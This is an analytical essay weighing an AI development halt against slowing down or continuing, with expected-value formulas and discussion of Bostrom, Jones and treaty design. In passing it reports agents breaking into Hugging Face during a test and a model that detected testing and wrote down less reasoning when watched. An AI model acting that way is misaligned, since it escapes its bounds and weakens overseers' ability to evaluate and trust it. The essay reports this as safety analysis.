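Even a halt that governments could agree on and enforce might be a mistake. It would delay new medicines and economic growth, and if it collapsed, it could leave the world in more danger than before. Premise 6 is that stopping is better than either slowing down or continuing with safeguards.

### The break-even point

Let q be the chance that a halt holds, D the cut in the risk of catastrophe if it does, and L the loss from a catastrophe. Let C be the cost of trying and F the extra harm if the halt fails. A halt is worth attempting when:

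qDL > C + (1 − q)F

Suppose D is 0.05 (five percentage points), L is 100, C is 2 and F is 1. The left side is then 5q and the right side is 3 − q, so q must exceed one half. In general, q must exceed (C + F)/(DL + F), and the answer moves quickly with D:

| Cut in the risk of catastrophe | Chance of holding that a halt needs |
|---|---|
| 2 points or less | Not worth attempting, even if certain to hold |
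| 5 points | Above 50% |
| 10 points | Above 27% |
| 20 points | Above 14% |

If L stands for the death of everyone alive, one unit equals about 82 million deaths, so a C of 2 is as bad as about 164 million deaths. An F of 1 is as bad as raising the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point.

D is only the part of the risk that a halt would remove. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and expects a halt to halve it should set D at ten percentage points. Someone who puts the chance at 5% can set D no higher than five points, so the halt would need at least an even chance of holding to do more good than harm.

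The formula is crude because it treats a halt as either succeeding or failing, when a real one might hold for three years and then collapse. It also counts C in full in both cases, although people would lose the benefits of new AI only while the halt lasted.

### Lives and growth forgone

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might learn to cure. Nick Bostrom (2026) uses this figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to argue that a world without superintelligence isn't safe either. That is 62 million deaths a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths from its first day, C would reach 2 after just over two and a half years of delay.

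*AI pause can be the best course of action* accepts that people would die preventable deaths during a five-year pause, but argues that pausing could still be right if the risk of ruin were only 5%. Five years of deaths come to 3.8% of the population, so a pause would prevent slightly more deaths than it allowed if it removed the whole 5% risk, but not if it removed only half.

The real number of deaths from a delay is probably lower, since new treatments need trials and factories no matter how clever their inventor is. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They add that a delay causes no extra deaths if superintelligence would kill the same people anyway, but that argument works only for readers who already share their near certainty that it would.

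A halt would also leave people free to use existing models. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, thinks today's models alone could transform science and medicine, and Semafor's *View* predicts they will support years of economic growth if data centres keep expanding. Most businesses are far from making full use of the AI they could already buy. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* contrasts AI's results in mathematics with a bank whose chatbot can't sort out a transfer.

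In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. His answer depends heavily on γ, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, but if γ is 2, each doubling improves life half as much as the one before, so the total gain is limited. Jones uses American data to value a year of life today at six times a year's consumption, which means that with γ at 2, even infinite consumption would improve life by only a sixth.

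| γ | Largest one-off risk worth taking for 10% growth | For infinite consumption at once | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make so much difference because extra years of life don't bring diminishing returns the way a second car does. In the last column, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years.

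Small changes in the risk can also reverse the answer. In a simpler version of the model, where γ is 1 and each year of using AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, the best policy is to use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best policy is never to start. A 2% chance of losing something worth six times consumption is equivalent to a 12% loss each year, which exceeds the 10% gain. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

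Jones's table compares using AI with never using it, so it measures the loss from a permanent ban. If γ is 2 and AI lengthens lives, giving up AI for good is as bad as a 29% chance of extinction. C would then be about 29, so a permanent ban would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 29 percentage points to do more good than harm. A temporary halt only postpones the gains, and Jones accepts that waiting may be best while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to cover pauses. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that some assumptions do favour a pause.

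### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom considers only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once beats never launching it when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

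This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom does not recommend a 97% gamble. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and that waiting could make the launch safer. In his timing model, safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying of other causes. The simplest version of his formula gives these waits:

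| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

In the 50% row, very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

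Many of these waits are probably too short. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, which gives them an average of 40 more years to live, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a rate of 0.76%. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a short delay. If the death rate is 1%, which allows for an ageing population, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from eight months to more than eight years.

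Bostrom also has a more detailed model, in which safety work goes fastest just after developers have built a system with general human-level ability, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. Under many assumptions, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying the system widely.

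Under this plan, a company would have to stop when its product has become most valuable and rivals may be weeks behind. The plan also assumes that people can study such a system safely before release, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Under Bostrom's model, people of Haggstrom's age, 58, should want superintelligence sooner than the young do, but Haggstrom fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

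### Whether future generations count

The case for a temporary halt is much stronger if people not yet born count too. If humanity could last another million years, a ten-year delay would give up one part in 100,000 of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom made a similar argument for long delays in 2003. He writes in the online version of his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he planned to include this perspective but set it aside. In reply to a critic of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct.

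One of Jones's results seems to count against a halt. With γ at 2 and AI offering infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer. Jones is again comparing using AI with never using it. Later generations could still have those longer lives after a temporary halt, so the result is an argument against a permanent ban but not against a delay.

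### How a halt could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, a pause too early may seem pointless, and people may then refuse to pause again when it matters.

A halt could also end with a sudden jump in capability. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a three-year halt would end with about 36 times as many chips. Developers could use them all at once, along with any better algorithms found during the halt, and society would have had no chance to learn from the models in between.

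Governments could avoid much of this jump by raising the limit in steps. If they let training runs triple in size every six months, a 36-fold increase would take about 20 months. They could also stop the stockpile of training chips from growing. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday propose a ten-year pause in which factories stop making chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training. Inspectors would have to watch the chips already in data centres, since those could still train models. The proposal also would not stop people from improving algorithms on paper.

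A halt that binds only careful developers might let careless ones get ahead. Suppose a careful developer's superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless developer's has a 30% chance. If the careless developer has a 20% chance of finishing first, the overall risk is 14%. If a failed halt raised that chance to 60%, the overall risk would rise to 22%. F would then be 8 instead of 1, and the halt in the original example would need a 77% chance of holding.

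A partial halt could let less careful developers finish first. How much this matters depends on how much a developer's care reduces the risk. If even the best developers would probably lose control of their AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it makes little difference who finishes first. People who trust the leading companies more have better reason to fear a partial halt. *We're Not Ready* supports a worldwide pause in principle but is less certain that a partial one would be good.

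Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty probably wouldn't hold back careless developers, and points out that four countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The number may be three, because Israel probably had them before the treaty. Either number is small for more than half a century, but even one developer building superintelligence in spite of a treaty might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

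A halt could also concentrate power in whoever runs the controls. Officials would decide who may train a model, and inference-only chips could let them decide which models anyone may run. They might exempt their own armed forces, which Bostrom warns would move work from companies to the military, where the public sees less of it. This danger exists even when a halt holds, so it belongs in C. If a halt carried a 1% chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as any other catastrophe, C would rise from 2 to 3 and the required q from 50% to 67%.

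A halt could concentrate power, but so could a race, as Scher and colleagues argue. This danger should therefore count against a halt only to the extent that it is greater under a halt than under a race. That depends on how the halt is designed, since a single world regulator would be more dangerous than several governments checking one another.

In November 2026 a post on LessWrong raised another objection, that a pause would permanently end investment in AI. For an investor who wants a return of 15% a year, a ten-year delay cuts the present value of later models' profits by about three-quarters (1 − 1/1.15^10). Investors would also know that governments had stopped the industry once and could do it again. American nuclear power is a discouraging precedent, because utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s.

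AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and it returned when the methods improved, so a loss of investment during a halt need not be permanent. Companies would also still earn money from existing models. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, which imagines a two-year international pause from the start of 2028, notes that money leaving one industry moves to its next-best use. Shareholders in AI companies could therefore lose far more than the economy as a whole. The objection that a halt would drive investors away also conflicts with the fear of a chip stockpile, because the stockpile would stop growing if investors stopped paying for chips.

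### Would anyone use the time?

A halt that only postpones the same dangerous launch does not reduce the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20%, and a halt allows extra safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. A two-year halt would cut the risk by 3.8 percentage points, and a ten-year halt would cut it by 13. If the work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, a ten-year halt would cut the risk by 1.9 points, which is too little to justify the halt in the original example.

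Researchers could still do a lot during a halt, because existing models have unsolved problems. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Both findings make a model's good behaviour in tests weaker evidence that it is safe. Researchers could look for better tests, and for ways to read a model's internal workings directly, without training anything more capable. Governments could use the time to improve computer security and prepare for epidemics.

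But progress on current models may not carry over to much stronger ones. A method that controls a system with human-level ability could fail on one that finds flaws in the method. *Financial costs of an AI pause* expresses doubt that two years would be enough to solve the alignment problem, and *We're Not Ready* says that even decades might not be enough. If so, people who want a short pause need another reason to expect it to help.

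Companies might also move their safety staff to other work or lay them off during a halt, because a large part of the staff's job is making the next model fit for release. Governments could prevent this by requiring companies to keep funding safety research, or by funding it themselves.

### What would count as a reason to resume

Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment, and found none that specifies when it should end because it has done its job. Most of them only explain how an unhappy member can leave. He then rated several conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute:

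| Condition for relaxing the limit | How well it tracks the danger | How easy it is to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | The date may arrive before anyone has made AI safer |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Safety under the limit says little about stronger systems |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | States may never agree to create something so powerful |
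| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts may disagree about how much is enough |

Opponents of AI could also cause incidents on purpose to keep the limit in place.

Conditions based on progress are the most sensible but the hardest to write. In one experiment that Finke describes, skilled testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If governments had made passing the first test a condition for resuming, they would have resumed with safeguards that the public could break within days.

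Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. Governments would sign a five-year agreement and set up an organisation to work out what developers must achieve. If members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

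Under this plan, a government that wants to resume can end the limit, whether or not AI is safer, by rejecting every proposal and refusing an extension. If the limit continued until everyone agreed to lift it, a single government could make it permanent. Bostrom worries that a limit could become permanent even if no government deliberately vetoed lifting it. He compares this to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but always decides to wait another minute. Which default is better depends on whether one thinks an unsafe launch or an endless ban would be worse.

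### Stopping, slowing down or carrying on

Continuing AI development with safeguards requires no treaty and gives up none of the benefits, but it relies on companies to apply the safeguards while they compete with one another. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. By her account, outside testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

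In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti argues that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence but wants other AI development to continue. He defines superintelligence as AI that can outcompete humanity and that no human can control. By that definition he is right, because people who build an uncontrollable system in 2035 instead of 2030 still can't control it. A temporary halt would fail for the same reason, and only a lasting ban would help.

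Amodei, who believes developers can build such systems safely if they have time, wants to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", as Cyprus Mail's *Not AI doom* (2026) quotes him. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, similarly argues in Axios' *First look* that a delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence would bring. His co-author Thomas Larsen wants the transition to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Plan A would also make AI companies publish almost everything except their models' parameters, so that outsiders could check their safety work during those years.

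Miotti's claim is too strong unless safety research achieves nothing. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, three extra years cut a 20% risk by 5.4 points. A slowdown also gives researchers a series of slightly stronger models to study, which a halt does not. But any of these models could get out of control, or speed up AI research so much that the slowdown fails. A slowdown is therefore a better bet than a halt if weaker systems give clear warning of what stronger ones will do, but a worse one if the danger arrives suddenly.

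A slowdown may also be easier to achieve than a halt, which can make it the better choice even though it reduces the risk less. Suppose a halt would cut the risk by 10 points but has only a 20% chance of holding, with C at 2 and F at 1 as before. Its expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 2 − 0.8, or −0.8. If a slowdown would cut the risk by 4 points and has a 60% chance of holding, with C and F each half as large, its expected value is 2.4 − 1 − 0.2, or +1.2. The halt becomes the better choice only if its chance of holding rises above 38%.

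Preparing inspections in advance would raise that chance and also help enforce a slowdown, so people who disagree about whether to choose a halt or a slowdown have reason to support much of the same preparation.
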